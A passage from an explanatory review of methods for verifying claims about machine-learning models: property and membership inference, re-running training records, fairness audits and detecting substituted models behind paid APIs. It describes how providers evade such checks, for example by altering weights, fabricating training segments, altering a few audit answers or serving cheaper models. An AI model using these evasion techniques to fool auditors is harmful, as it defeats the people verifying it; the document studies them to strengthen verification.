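The perfect scores at the ends of the census range could be useful for claims of exclusion, such as a lender's claim that it used no data on minors. But the closest alternative to 0% in these experiments was 10%. Duddu and colleagues did not test whether the classifier can distinguish 0% from 1%, which would be 500 forbidden records in a file of 50,000.

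Preparing the check takes little computation. On one A100 GPU, training 1,000 shadow models and ten attestation classifiers took 56 minutes for the census data, 2 hours 15 minutes for the citation graph and 6 hours 13 minutes for the X-rays. The verifier can check any number of provers against the same claim, whereas the two-server protocol needs a new run for every prover. The verifier needs a new classifier only if the required share changes.

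### What a pass is worth

Suppose a regulator requires about 50% women, and a share q of all lenders complies. Once a lender has passed, the chance that it complies is

0.13q / (0.13q + 0.05(1 − q)).

| Lenders that comply | Chance of compliance after a pass | Chance of compliance after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22% | 9% |
| 50% | 72% | 48% |
| 90% | 96% | 89% |

If half of all lenders comply, a pass raises the chance that a lender complies from 50% to 72%, while a failure lowers it only to 48%. The check also fails 87% of honest lenders, who must then prove their claim another way.

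The verifier can instead set the threshold so that only 5% of compliant lenders fail. In that case 77% of non-compliant lenders pass too, and a pass raises the chance of compliance only from 50% to 55%. A failure now lowers that chance to 18%, so a regulator could use the check to choose lenders for closer inspection. If the verifier sets the threshold so that the two error rates are equal, each is 41%, not much better than the 50% expected from random guessing.

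Error rates could be higher in practice. The 5% is an average over all the non-compliant shares tested, from 0% to 100%. A model trained on data that is 30% women probably resembles a compliant model more than one trained on no women does, so a lender that narrowly misses the requirement is likely to pass more than 5% of the time. The verifier's and prover's data also came from the same public dataset. If a lender's customers all live in one region and the verifier's data cover the whole country, the shadow models are trained on a different population from the lender's model, and the measured error rates may no longer apply.

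### Altered models

A dishonest lender can also alter its model after training. Duddu and colleagues made small changes to the first-layer weights of non-compliant models and measured how many then passed. The changes usually had little effect on accuracy. The attestation classifier accepted 100% of the altered models in all nine citation-graph settings and in several X-ray settings. For the claim that 40–60% of the people in the training data were white, it accepted 79%.

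The researchers then trained the classifier again with altered models among its examples. This helped in some experiments much more than in others.

| Experiment | Altered models accepted after retraining | Settings with more than 5% accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Citation graph | 0% | 0 of 9 |
| Hand X-rays | 0–25% | 1 of 7 |
| Census, share of women | 0–35% | 7 of 11 |
| Census, share of white people | 0–35% | 8 of 11 |

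In a few settings, retraining the classifier brought no improvement. For the claim that 50–70% of people in the training data were white, it accepted 31% of altered models both before and after retraining. For the 70–90% claim, the acceptance rate rose from 10% to 19%.

Duddu and colleagues conclude that retraining makes the method adversarially robust. Their definition of robustness requires acceptably few false acceptances even when the prover misbehaves. If the limit is 5%, as it is for honest provers in their experiments, the method fails in 16 of 38 settings. For the claim of about 50% women, the retrained classifier accepts 22% of altered models. When its threshold is set to accept 5% of unaltered non-compliant models, it accepts only 14% of honest, compliant ones. The paper gives no threshold for the 22%, so the two figures may not be strictly comparable, but they hardly support calling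 the check robust for the lender's claim.

The conclusion is fair for the citation graph and for nearly all the X-ray claims, as long as the prover alters its model in the way the researchers tested. The classifier was not trained on other kinds of alteration, and no theorem bounds how many of these would pass. In the later *LAMINATOR* paper, Duddu and colleagues list accuracy among the drawbacks of this scheme.

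### Language models fine-tuned on conversations

Property inference should work better on a language model trained on whole conversations than on the lender's classifier. The classifier only labels applicants, while the language model learns to write both sides of a conversation, so it also has to learn how often the person asking is a woman.

Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, tested this on three open models with about 7 to 8 billion weights. They fine-tuned the models on sets of 6,500 conversations between patients and doctors, in which 30%, 50% or 70% of the patients were women. They then estimated that share from text the models generated, not from the weights. In one method, they had a model write patients' messages and counted how many came from women. In the other, they trained 35 to 42 shadow models to learn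 how the share of women affects the frequency of words such as "his" and "female".

When the models were fine-tuned on whole conversations, counting missed the true share by 0.6 to 5.6 percentage points on average, depending on the model and the share. When they had learned to write only the doctors' answers, counting was off by up to 47 points, because patients mostly reveal their sex in the questions. Word frequencies reduced the error in this case to between 7 and 22 points. They were much less accurate when the shadow models started from a different base model than the target. In one comparison, the error for shares of 30% and 70% rose from about 7 points to 20.

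The base model can also distort the estimate. In another training set, about 10.6% of the conversations concerned childbirth, and the estimates were off by 5 to 8 percentage points. Before fine-tuning, one of the models mentioned childbirth in only 0.3% of its texts, and Huang and colleagues suspect that safety training had made it avoid the topic.

An error of one or two percentage points would be small enough to check a claim that the training data is about 50% women. But the researchers tested only nine fine-tuned models for each base model and type of fine-tuning, far too few to set a threshold with a 5% false acceptance rate. They also studied property inference as a threat to confidentiality, and no one appears to have tried using it to attest a language model's training data.

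A method that hides a property from an attacker also hides it from a verifier. In *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2026) further trained fine-tuned models to conceal the share of women among the patients in their training data. The average error of the counting method rose from 3.5 points to between 14 and 17, and the error of the word-frequency estimates rose from 3 points to between 7 and 8. Whatever the true share, the models now wrote as if about half the patients were women, with an average deviation of 4 points. Their medical answers were as good as before. The researchers acknowledge that the method could obscure properties that ought to be public, such as demographic bias. If a verifier relied on generated text, a model trained on data in which 30% of patients were women could pass as balanced.

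### Membership inference as evidence about particular records

Some claims concern particular records rather than a share of the training data. A bank may suspect that the lender trained on customer files without permission, or the lender may claim that it used no medical records. Membership inference estimates from a model whether a given record was in its training data. It usually relies on the model's loss, which tends to be lower on records the model was trained on. Some records have a low loss under any model, so the better methods compare this loss with that of a reference model trained without the record.

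*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das et al., 2024) argues that a membership inference test can't prove that a model was trained on a particular record, because nobody can bound the test's false positive rate. This rate is the chance that the test flags the record when the model wasn't trained on it. Measuring it would require training the model many times without the record and counting how often the test flags the record anyway. This costs too much for a large commercial model, and outsiders don't know the rest of the training data.

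Researchers have used other records as substitutes, for example articles published after the model's training. These articles mention later events, so the test may only be detecting their date. Even a perfect match in style and topic would not be enough, as Zhang and colleagues show with a hypothetical example. Suppose models trained without record x still have a low loss on x half the time, by chance, but always have a high loss on other unseen records. A test that flags low losses has a false positive rate of 50% for x, but measuring that rate on the other records gives 0%. Unpublished drafts of the same article don't solve the problem either, because publishing an article affects other texts that the model may learn from, such as pages that quote it.

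Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, carried out the missing comparison for OLMo 2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights whose developers have published its training data and the order in which the model saw them. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of its pretraining, replacing some of the original text with new documents. The new documents came from 7,814 pairs matched by source, length and difficulty, with one document from each pair chosen by coin toss. The published model, which had seen neither document in any pair, served as the reference, and it was a better reference than a real verifier would ever have.

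With the threshold set to flag 1% of documents that were not in the training data, the test flagged 3.8% of the documents that had appeared in training once. Refining the score raised this to 8.8%, and setting a separate threshold for each type of source raised it to 31.4%. Repetition improved detection much more, and the test flagged most research papers once they had appeared in training somewhere between four and eight times.

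The experiment also revealed a source of false positives. Because the new documents included many research papers, the model became better at predicting research papers in general. The average log-probability per token rose by 0.042 for papers it had never been trained on, while training on a particular paper added only 0.023. A verifier who compared the model with an earlier version and took any improvement on a paper as proof that it was used in training would wrongly flag many unused papers.

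The test flags 3.8% of documents that were in the training data and 1% of those that were not. If half of all tested documents were in the training data, a flagged document has a 79% chance of having been in it, and an unflagged document still has a 49% chance. *Difficulty Calibration Across Time for Membership Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026), which deals with image generators, likewise warns that a negative result doesn't prove exclusion. This is a serious limitation for attestation because the lender will often want to show that it did not use certain records. For such a claim, every missed record is a false acceptance, and the test misses 96% of the documents used in training.

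Testing many records together gives much stronger evidence. Banaei and colleagues calculate that 13 matched pairs are enough to detect the use of a collection with 80% probability, at a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the verifier's only reference is the published model from before the final training stage, it needs 87 pairs. A bank with thousands of customer files could supply enough of them, but it would also need comparable files that the lender definitely did not use. Banaei and colleagues also assume that the lender trained on the whole collection.

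According to *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026), earlier tests for collections assume that documents are independent, and their error rates are not guaranteed when documents depend on one another. For example, five loan applications from the same family don't count as five separate pieces of evidence.

Membership tests also often flag unseen records that resemble a training record. Rezaei and Liu (2022) found this in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* and described how a company accused in court could use it to discredit the auditor. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) concludes that a positive score is not valid proof that a model used one exact record. For example, a customer on the bank's list might have applied to the lender directly, with almost the same details. The tests can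 also miss records that were used in training, since paraphrased training text makes the signal unreliable, according to *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026). According to *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023), a model's owner can plausibly contest even a correct positive result.

A data owner who prepares in advance can limit the false positive rate after all. In an example by Zhang and colleagues, a news publisher adds a random nine-digit number to each article before putting it online. Later, it computes the model's loss on the article's real number and on the alternatives, and ranks them from lowest to highest. If the model never saw the real number, each of the N possible numbers is equally likely to be the real one, so the chance that it ranks among the k lowest is at most

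k / N.

With a billion possible numbers, the chance that the real one lands among the lowest million by luck is at most one in a thousand. This bound holds for any model and any other training data because the publisher supplies the randomness, much as the auditor's random sample provides the guarantee in the commit-sample-prove protocol. A bank could mark the files it licenses in the same way. Zhang and colleagues also accept as evidence watermarks that the owner adds before publication and long passages of the owner's text that the model reproduces.

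These methods can show that a model used the data, but not that it didn't. An unremarkable rank may only mean that the model failed to memorise the number. To prove that it left out the bank's files, the lender would need a proof of training on a committed dataset and a proof that the dataset doesn't contain those files.

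## Checking a training record by re-running parts of it

A cryptographic proof of a deep network's training can take months to produce. It takes much less computation for the lender to keep a record of its training and let a verifier repeat parts of it. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) calls such a record a training transcript. It contains the training data in the order the model saw them, the settings (such as the learning rate and the random seed), and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at regular intervals. The verifier usually needs all of this, so the lender has to trust the verifier with confidential material.

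The lender's classifier trains in seconds, so a verifier could repeat the whole run. For a large language model, that would take as much computing as the original training. The verifier therefore re-runs only some segments of the training, each spanning the steps from one checkpoint to the next.

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues introduced this method in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), mainly so that the owner of a stolen model could show who had trained it. Shavit describes the procedure as follows:

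1. The trainer hands over the record.
2. The verifier checks that the starting weights look random.
3. It picks several pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, Wᵢ and Wᵢ₊ₖ, that lie k training steps apart.
4. It loads Wᵢ, trains for k steps on the recorded batches, and obtains W′ᵢ₊ₖ.
5. It accepts the segment if ‖Wᵢ₊ₖ − W′ᵢ₊ₖ‖ < ε.

The double bars stand for the distance between two sets of weights, and ε is the tolerance. According to *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), the original method picked the segments where the weights had changed most.

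### Why the verifier needs a tolerance

An honest trainer and an honest verifier can get different weights because computers round after every addition, which makes the result depend on the order of the additions. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in a common 16-bit format. Adding 65,504, −65,504 and 1 from left to right gives 1. Adding the last two numbers first gives −65,503, which rounds to −65,504, so the total is 0. Different GPUs add in different orders. The dot product of the same two lists of four numbers is 0 on NVIDIA's L40S and 0.0020 on its A100.

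Such differences grow over thousands of steps. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) used the same software, random seed and deterministic settings on three types of GPU and got three different models. Repeated runs on one type gave identical weights.

A tolerance wide enough for honest differences also leaves room for false records. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, measured how much. They divide the verifier's discrepancy by the distance the segment moved the weights:

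e = ‖ŵ − w′‖ / ‖ŵ − w‖,

where w is the recorded start, w′ the recorded end and ŵ the end that the verifier reaches. A perfect repeat gives e = 0. If the trainer skipped the segment and recorded the same weights at both ends, e is 1. The verifier trains a model of its own, re-runs segments of it, and sets the tolerance at ten times the largest error it sees. For small image classifiers, this produced tolerances from 0.05 to 0.84. One false record passed under a tolerance of 0.65, because the trainer had really computed 35 of the 50 steps in the segment that the verifier checked, and the error was only 0.58.

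Later research also produced records that passed the 2021 check without the claimed training.

### Committing to the data before training

*Proof-of-Learning* defends against outsiders who want to use less computation than the original training took. A lender that wants to hide part of its data is harder to stop because it has the true record and may be willing to use more computation. Shavit therefore defines a stricter goal, called proof of training transcript. The verifier must accept a true record with probability above 1 − δ₁. No method that runs in less than time F may turn a true record into one with substantially different data or settings that passes with probability above 1 − δ₂. A good procedure makes F very large, δ₁ close to 0 and δ₂ close to 1.

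Shavit has no procedure that provably achieves this, but proposes two rules that make false records harder to construct. The trainer must generate its starting weights from a short seed with a public random number generator, so it can't present an already trained model as a fresh start. It must also commit to the data and settings before training, when it doesn't yet know the final weights and so can't tailor a false record to them. The trainer commits without knowing the verifier's tests, so the verifier can keep some of them secret.

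Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, tie the seed to the data. For records d₁ to dₐ and a hash function H, the seed is

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r),

where ∘ means joining the values end to end and r is a 32-bit number that the trainer picks, so that it can run several experiments on the same data. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the data. If the lender later changed one character in one record, it would get a different seed and an unrelated order. The verifier can then test whether the checkpoints fit the order that follows from the declared data.

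The rule can't cover reinforcement learning, where the data don't exist until the model produces them. Random starting weights are also no safeguard for models with a single linear layer, because training leads to nearly the same final weights from any start. The same should be true of logistic regression.

### What a model remembers of recent batches

To test the order, Choi and colleagues use an effect that they believe nobody had documented before. A language model does slightly better on texts it has just been trained on, and this advantage fades as training continues. They measure it for a text d and a checkpoint W as

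M(d, W) = average loss on validation texts − loss on d,

where validation texts are texts that the trainer holds out of training. Suppose the average validation loss is 3.30 before a segment and 3.25 after it, while the loss on one of the segment's texts falls from 3.28 to 3.15. M rises from 0.02 to 0.10, a jump of 0.08. The validation loss corrects for the model's general improvement, so the jump suggests that the model trained on this text in this segment.

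In a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, average memorization of each segment's texts was highest at the checkpoint right after that segment. The same pattern appeared in Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published the exact order of the training data. The pattern was clearer in the 1-billion-weight version than in the 70-million-weight one, where it became faint near the end of training.

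The verifier compares the jumps for texts from the claimed segment with the median jump for texts from the whole dataset. If the claimed order is false, each jump is equally likely to fall above or below that median, so the chance that 65 or more out of 100 fall above it is about 0.2%.

The verifier can also use memorization to limit how many texts the trainer could have skipped. Texts that the trainer secretly skipped should behave like validation texts, so 10% of them should have jumps as low as the lowest 10% of validation jumps. If the trainer skipped a share κ of a segment, at least κ × 10% of the segment's texts should have jumps that low. If the verifier finds only 2%, κ is at most about 20%. A high limit on κ doesn't prove that the trainer skipped anything, but it is a reason to re-run the segment.

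### How the combined protocol chooses segments

Choi and colleagues combine these tests. The verifier recomputes the seed, the starting weights and the order of the data, and then examines every segment on a small sample of texts. It puts a segment on the list for re-running if:

- the memorization tests suggest a wrong order or too many skipped texts,
- the validation loss jumps at that checkpoint, or
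- the weights moved unusually far compared with neighbouring segments.

The verifier also re-runs some segments chosen at random, because a trainer who used undeclared data in every segment would leave no outliers. If a re-run ends outside the tolerance, the verifier treats this as strong evidence of a false record and investigates further.

The researchers tried the tests on false records of a GPT-2 training run with 18,000 steps and 8.8 billion tokens.

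| False record | Extent | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints from two runs joined together | All checkpoints after the ninth came from the second run | A jump in the weights and no memory of the earlier segments |
| Checkpoints calculated as averages instead of trained | All intermediate checkpoints after the fifth | No memory of the claimed data |
| Undeclared extra data | One segment with 50% more text from the same source, or 5% program code | An unusually large change in the weights, then re-running |
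| Declared data left out | 5%, 50% or 95% of the texts | Too many texts with small memorization jumps |

The memorization tests detected none of the undeclared data, because a verifier can't measure how well a model remembers texts the verifier has never seen. Only re-running the segment confirmed that the record was falsified.

The new tests take 1.3% as much computing as the training. The verifier samples 1% of the texts and needs about four loss calculations for each, and each calculation takes about a third as much computing as training on the text (4 × 0.01 × 1/3). Re-running segments adds to this. The GPT-2 run had 18 segments, so re-running one adds 5.6%, and re-running three brings the total to 18%. With more frequent checkpoints, each segment would take less computing to repeat, but the trainer would have to store more data.

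Choi and colleagues call their protocol heuristic and list what it misses, including modest amounts of extra data in a few segments and small direct changes to the weights. The protocol therefore can't yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors. A lender that trained on a few thousand forbidden medical records could also pass. The tests might need changes for models trained with many passes over a small dataset, like the lender's classifier.

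### The chance of missing a falsified segment

Suppose a record has 1,000 segments, the verifier re-runs k of them at random, and every falsified segment fails when re-run. If f segments are false, the chance that the sample contains none of them is

(1 − f/1000) × (1 − f/999) × … × (1 − f/(1000 − k + 1)).

For a falsified share s, this is never more than (1 − s)ᵏ, the simpler bound that Nguyen and colleagues use.

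| Segments re-run | Share of training repeated | Missed if 1 is false | Missed if 10 are false | Missed if 100 are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 99% | 90% | 35% |
| 29 | 2.9% | 97% | 74% | 4.5% |
| 100 | 10% | 90% | 35% | under 0.01% |
| 300 | 30% | 70% | 3% | practically 0% |

If a tenth of a run's segments are false, re-running 29 segments chosen at random will catch at least one of them with at least 95% probability, however long the run is. If only one of the 1,000 segments is false, the verifier would have to re-run 950 to have a 95% chance of finding it. Random re-running can therefore show that a trainer did most of the work it claims, but it gives little evidence about whether one short stretch contained the bank's customer files.

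In experiments with models of up to 500,000 weights, Nguyen and colleagues checked 10 segments per run. When the trainer had fabricated 10% of the run, 31% to 49% of the false records passed, depending on the type of model, compared with a predicted maximum of 35%. The 49% rate was mostly due to chance, because the verifier had drawn no fabricated segment from 21 of the 22 false records that passed. With 30% fabricated, 2% to 4% passed, and with half fabricated, none did. Re-running the 10 segments took under 1.5 seconds, but the whole check took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as retraining the model, mainly because the verifier had to train its own model to set the tolerance.

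The bound holds only if the trainer can't predict which segments the verifier will re-run. The trainer has to commit to all checkpoints before the verifier picks any segments, because a trainer who knew that no more would be picked could fabricate the rest without being caught. The verifier must also check that each segment starts with the weights that ended the previous one, and that the last segment ends with the submitted model. Otherwise the trainer could present a valid record of training a different model.

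### Reproducing the weights exactly

If the trainer and verifier could compute identical weights, the verifier could compare hashes without needing a tolerance. Srivastava and colleagues achieve this by training with 64-bit numbers and rounding to 32 bits after each layer. Rounding removes most differences between GPUs, but not those that straddle a rounding boundary. If one GPU computes 2.4999 and another 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers turns them into 2 and 3. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded values close to a boundary, and the verifier rounds them the same way.

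With these logs, a verifier exactly reproduced the full training of ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, and the fine-tuning of GPT-2, for every pairing of three GPU types. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and checking took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The GPT-2 logs take about 20 megabytes per step, while saving the weights would take 2.78 gigabytes per step. The verifier needed only about 20 to 25 of the logged decisions per step, so most of the log storage is wasted. A dishonest trainer could still choose among models that differ in those few roundings, but all of them would come from the agreed data and settings.

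Arun and colleagues instead fix the order of the additions, so that different GPUs produce the same bits without a log. Training a Llama model with 1 billion weights took 67% longer on an A100 GPU with 40 gigabytes of memory and 374% longer on an older T4. Fine-tuning one with 8 billion weights took 126% longer on a larger A100. The method works only on a single GPU and only with 32-bit numbers, although many models are now trained in shorter formats.

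Exact reproduction also makes disputes easy to settle. In *Verde*, a client gives the same training job to two companies. If their results differ, they compare hashes of, say, 20 checkpoints, find the first that differs, and repeat only that stretch with 20 finer checkpoints. They continue until a single step remains, and then compare the operations within that step. Each company repeats at most

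1/20 + 1/400 + 1/8000 + … ≈ 5.3%

of the training. The client has to recompute only one operation, such as a matrix product, to see who is wrong. This guarantees the correct result if at least one company is honest, but both have to do the entire training.

Badash and colleagues leave the trainer's software unchanged. They probed how NVIDIA's matrix units round and add, then built a simulator that reproduces the results on an ordinary processor. It matched the hardware in all 100,000 random tests of small matrix products. The simulator takes 41 to 53 seconds to multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, so a verifier could check individual operations but not long segments of training. The researchers haven't yet connected the simulator to a complete model.

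### Language models trained on many GPUs

Large models train on thousands of GPUs, and dividing the work differently changes the order of the additions. Developers have their own reasons to want repeatable results, and *DASH* (2026) describes deterministic training as increasingly standard in industry. The deterministic version of attention lowers throughput by up to 37.9%, but *DASH* speeds up its backward pass by a factor of up to 1.28 by rescheduling the work. Two papers from November 2026 deal with how the work is divided. *CertiSum* (2026) concerns bitwise-identical training in a 4-bit format across different hardware platforms and layouts, and *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (2026) concerns reinforcement learning. If a trainer adopts such methods for its own purposes, a verifier can re-run segments of the training and require an exact match, with little extra work for the trainer.

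Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, tested a record-keeping system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, including runs spread over several machines. After every training step, the system adds a short fingerprint of the weights and hashes of the batch to a signed chain. It also replays randomly chosen steps. Because the chain covers every step, a verifier can ask whether the trainer used a particular text and, with access to the training data, can also confirm that the trainer left a text out. With the system, training the largest model took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory.

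These low figures depend on a program that signs the chain on the trainer's own machine. Liu and Sharma disguise its code and assume that the trainer can't forge its behaviour or extract its keys. A lender that did either could sign a false chain, so a bank that relies on the exclusion claim trusts this program as well as the hashes. Liu and Sharma also describe a version that replaces the program with a zero-knowledge proof system, but the measured overheads don't apply to it.

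Two proposals for AI treaties modelled on arms control would apply re-running to the largest training runs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests re-running random parts of declared workloads and checking every segment with tests that need little compute, to detect records pieced together from different runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) would re-run the work in a data centre that both sides trust. It warns that this requires access to the training code, which governments might one day guard as closely as the locations of their nuclear weapons.

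## Testing a model through its answers

A bank considering the lender's classifier may have no access to its weights or training record, but it can still submit applications and read the answers. With this black-box access, a verifier can measure a property of the answers, such as fairness, or test whether the service runs the model that the provider declared. Both require little computation and no cryptographic proof. However, the provider sees the questions before answering them.

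### How few answers a provider has to alter

In an audit of demographic parity, the lender passes if the gap d between the two groups' rates of favourable answers is at most a tolerance ε in either direction. Suppose ε is 5 percentage points and the audit set has 200 women and 200 men. The classifier predicts a high income, the favourable answer, for 88 women (44%) and 100 men (50%). The gap is 6 points, so the lender should fail. If the lender falsely reports the favourable answer for two more women, their rate rises to 45%, the gap falls to 5 points, and the lender passes.

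Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, prove that hiding an excess gap takes at least

(|d| − ε) · n_min

altered answers, where n_min is the size of the smaller group. In the example, this is 0.01 × 200 = 2. Unbalanced audit sets make cheating easier still. With 40 women among the 400 applicants, one altered answer moves the gap by 2.5 points. A one-point excess means little in an audit of this size anyway, because chance alone typically puts the measured gap about 5 points away from the true one. But even hiding 10 points in the balanced set takes only 20 alterations.

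An auditor can try to catch alterations with canaries, which are queries whose true answers it already knows, for example because it submitted the same applications earlier as an ordinary customer. If the provider alters m of n answers and can't recognise the canaries, the chance that at least one of k canaries exposes it is

1 − (1 − m/n)ᵏ.

With 20 canaries and 2 altered answers among 400, the chance of detecting an alteration is 1 − (1 − 2/400)²⁰, or about 10%. To reach 90%, the auditor would need to know about 270 of the 400 answers in advance, and it could then estimate the gap with almost no help from the provider.

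Providers react to audits they can see. Godinot and colleagues cite a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the keywords Japanese regulators used to look for scams in its public ad library, then ran the same searches and deleted the ads that came up.

### Hiding the audit set with private information retrieval

As a remedy, Godinot and colleagues propose making the provider answer many more questions than the auditor will look at. Their method relies on private information retrieval, a cryptographic way to read one entry of a database without revealing which one.

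1. The regulator and the lender agree on a large candidate set, say 2,000 applicants.
2. The lender runs its classifier on all of them and stores the answers in a table. It sends the regulator a digest of the table, which works like a commitment, so it can't change the answers later.
3. The regulator secretly draws 400 of the 2,000 applicants at random as its audit set and includes its canaries.
4. For each of these applicants, the regulator sends an encrypted request. The lender computes an encrypted reply from the whole table.
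5. The regulator decrypts the replies, checks the canaries and calculates the gap.

Step 4 works because the encryption scheme allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. Suppose a row of the table holds the answers 1, 0, 1 and 1, and the regulator wants the third. It encrypts the numbers 0, 0, 1 and 0 separately and sends them. The lender multiplies each by its own answer and adds up the results, which gives an encryption of

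1·0 + 0·0 + 1·1 + 1·0 = 1.

An encrypted 0 looks no different from an encrypted 1, so the lender can't tell which answer it has just returned.

The method takes little computation. A 128-kilobyte table holds about a million yes-or-no answers, and one lookup in it takes 1.1 milliseconds and 8 kilobytes of traffic. At that size, the regulator's 400 lookups would finish in under half a second, not counting a one-time preparation of the table. A lookup in an 8-gigabyte table takes 3.6 seconds and 2.4 megabytes of traffic. The lender also has to run its classifier on all the candidates, but it doesn't have to prove any of those runs.

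Godinot and colleagues measured the benefit by simulating providers that want to hide half of their gap. The table shows the results with 20 canaries, each assumed to have an 80% chance of going unrecognised. COMPAS is a dataset on US defendants' risk of reoffending.

| Data and groups | Altered answers, ordinary audit | Altered answers, hidden audit set | Detection, ordinary audit | Detection, hidden audit set |
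|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card defaults, by gender | 38 of 6,750 | 152 of 13,500 | 8.6% | 16.6% |
| COMPAS, by gender | 20 of 1,389 | 79 of 2,778 | 20.7% | 36.9% |
| COMPAS, by race | 39 of 1,389 | 156 of 2,778 | 36.5% | 60.1% |
| Hate speech, by language | 7 of 18,225 | 26 of 36,450 | 0.6% | 1.1% |

The detection rate roughly doubles but stays very low where one group is small. In the hate speech data, where the smaller group makes up 8% of the candidates, even 50 canaries expose the provider less than 3% of the time.

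The doubling owes a lot to the way the researchers set up the comparison. A provider that can't see the audit set has to allow for bad luck, because a random sample may show a larger gap than the candidate set as a whole. To pass with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to push the gap on the candidate set below the tolerance by a margin of

√(2 · ln(4/δ) / n_min).

For the credit card data, this margin is 4.7 points and the tolerance is 1.4 points, so the provider can't achieve the margin. The same is true in all seven experimental settings. The researchers therefore had the provider remove its whole gap, which takes twice as many alterations per candidate as removing half.

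A provider that accepts a risk of failing is harder to catch. Suppose the lender alters 10 answers on 2,000 balanced candidates, which lowers the gap by one point, exactly to the tolerance. It then passes about half the time. Because 10 in 2,000 is the same share as 2 in 400, the canaries expose the lender no more often than in an ordinary audit. The protocol therefore deters cheating best when a failed audit has serious consequences.

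The digest also doesn't prove that the table came from the model that serves customers. A lender could fill the table with a fairer model's answers, and only the canaries could reveal the substitution. Godinot and colleagues note that the regulator wouldn't need a shared list of candidates if the provider ran its committed model on encrypted applications, but this takes far more computation.

### What a limited number of queries leaves open

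Suppose the lender answers every query honestly and replaces its classifier after the audit. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how unfair the new model can be if it still gives the same answers on the audit set. Let N be the number of people whose answers the company could flip to widen the gap, B the number of people the auditor checks, and s_max the size of the larger group. Whichever people the auditor picks, the company can widen the gap by at least

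(N − B) / s_max.

Suppose the audited classifier predicts a high income for half of 1,000 men and half of 1,000 women, so the gap is zero. To widen it, the lender could raise the predictions for the 500 men predicted to have low incomes and lower them for the 500 women predicted to have high incomes, so N is 1,000. If an auditor checks 400 people, all from those 1,000, the lender could still create a gap of up to (1,000 − 400) / 1,000, or 60 percentage points.

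In practice, the auditor also wants the audit set to reflect the model's actual fairness, so the auditor has less freedom to concentrate on the people whose answers matter most. In this example, if the set must contain equal numbers of men and women and show a gap within 5 points of the true one, Verma and colleagues' formula gives a possible gap of 79 points.

These figures apply to a company that can deploy any model, including one that memorises the audit set. When the researchers restricted the company to logistic regression or a neural network, the gaps stayed below the theoretical values and shrank as the auditor checked more people. The bounds are consistent with the usual statistics of sampling, because a random sample of 400 estimates the fairness of the model that answered, not of a model chosen afterwards. A lender can't switch models if it commits to its weights before the audit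 and proves that each later answer came from them. Without such proofs, the verifier has to work out from the answers whether the model has changed.

### Services that sell one model and run another

Most research on this question concerns language models, because a company that sells access to a large model can save money by secretly running a smaller one. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, a 2026 paper on auditing model gateways, distinguishes substitution, in which another model answers every request, from dilution, in which it answers only some.

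In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited three unofficial resellers of models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. They used a fingerprinting tool that sends a model a fixed set of questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. For 11 of the 24 models on offer, the closest match was not the model advertised. Two resellers' "GPT-5" most resembled an open model with 9 billion weights. In a controlled test, the tool wrongly rejected 3% of honest services and wrongly accepted 5% of dishonest ones, so chance is unlikely to explain the 11 mismatches.

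A correct fingerprint doesn't guarantee the advertised quality. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched its fingerprint at all three resellers, but its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37% there, compared with 84% through Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues suspect the resellers ran the real model but allowed it little or no reasoning before answering.

### Two-sample tests on text

A fingerprint can identify only models in its database. A two-sample test instead asks whether two sets of texts could have come from the same source, one from the service and one from a copy of the declared model that the verifier trusts. Model equality testing, which Gao, Liang and Guestrin introduced, measures similarity by counting the positions at which two texts agree. If P is the declared model and Q the service, the test statistic is

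similarity within P + similarity within Q − 2 × similarity between P and Q.

Suppose the declared model answers "yes" to a question 50% of the time and the service answers "yes" 90% of the time, with both otherwise answering "no". Two answers from the declared model agree with probability 0.5, two from the service with probability 0.82, and one from each with probability 0.5. The statistic is 0.5 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.32. It would be 0 for identical models, but an estimate from a limited number of answers is rarely exactly 0. The verifier therefore pools the answers, repeatedly splits them at random into two groups, and recalculates the statistic for each split. If fewer than 5% of the splits give a value at least as large as the original, the verifier rejects the service.

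Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried this test and several simpler methods on quantized copies. A quantized copy stores each weight in fewer bits, typically 8 instead of 16, which saves memory and changes the answers only slightly.

- Classifiers trained to recognise a model by its style were right 49–52% of the time, no better than guessing. Earlier research had reported about 98% for telling different models apart.
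- Asking a model who it is reveals its family at most, and a hidden instruction can change the reply.
- Benchmark scores barely differ. Llama 3 70B got 78.2% on a general-knowledge test, and its 8-bit copy got 77.8%.
- Exact comparison fails even when both sides always pick the likeliest token. Across 100 prompts, no service's output fully matched that of a local copy.
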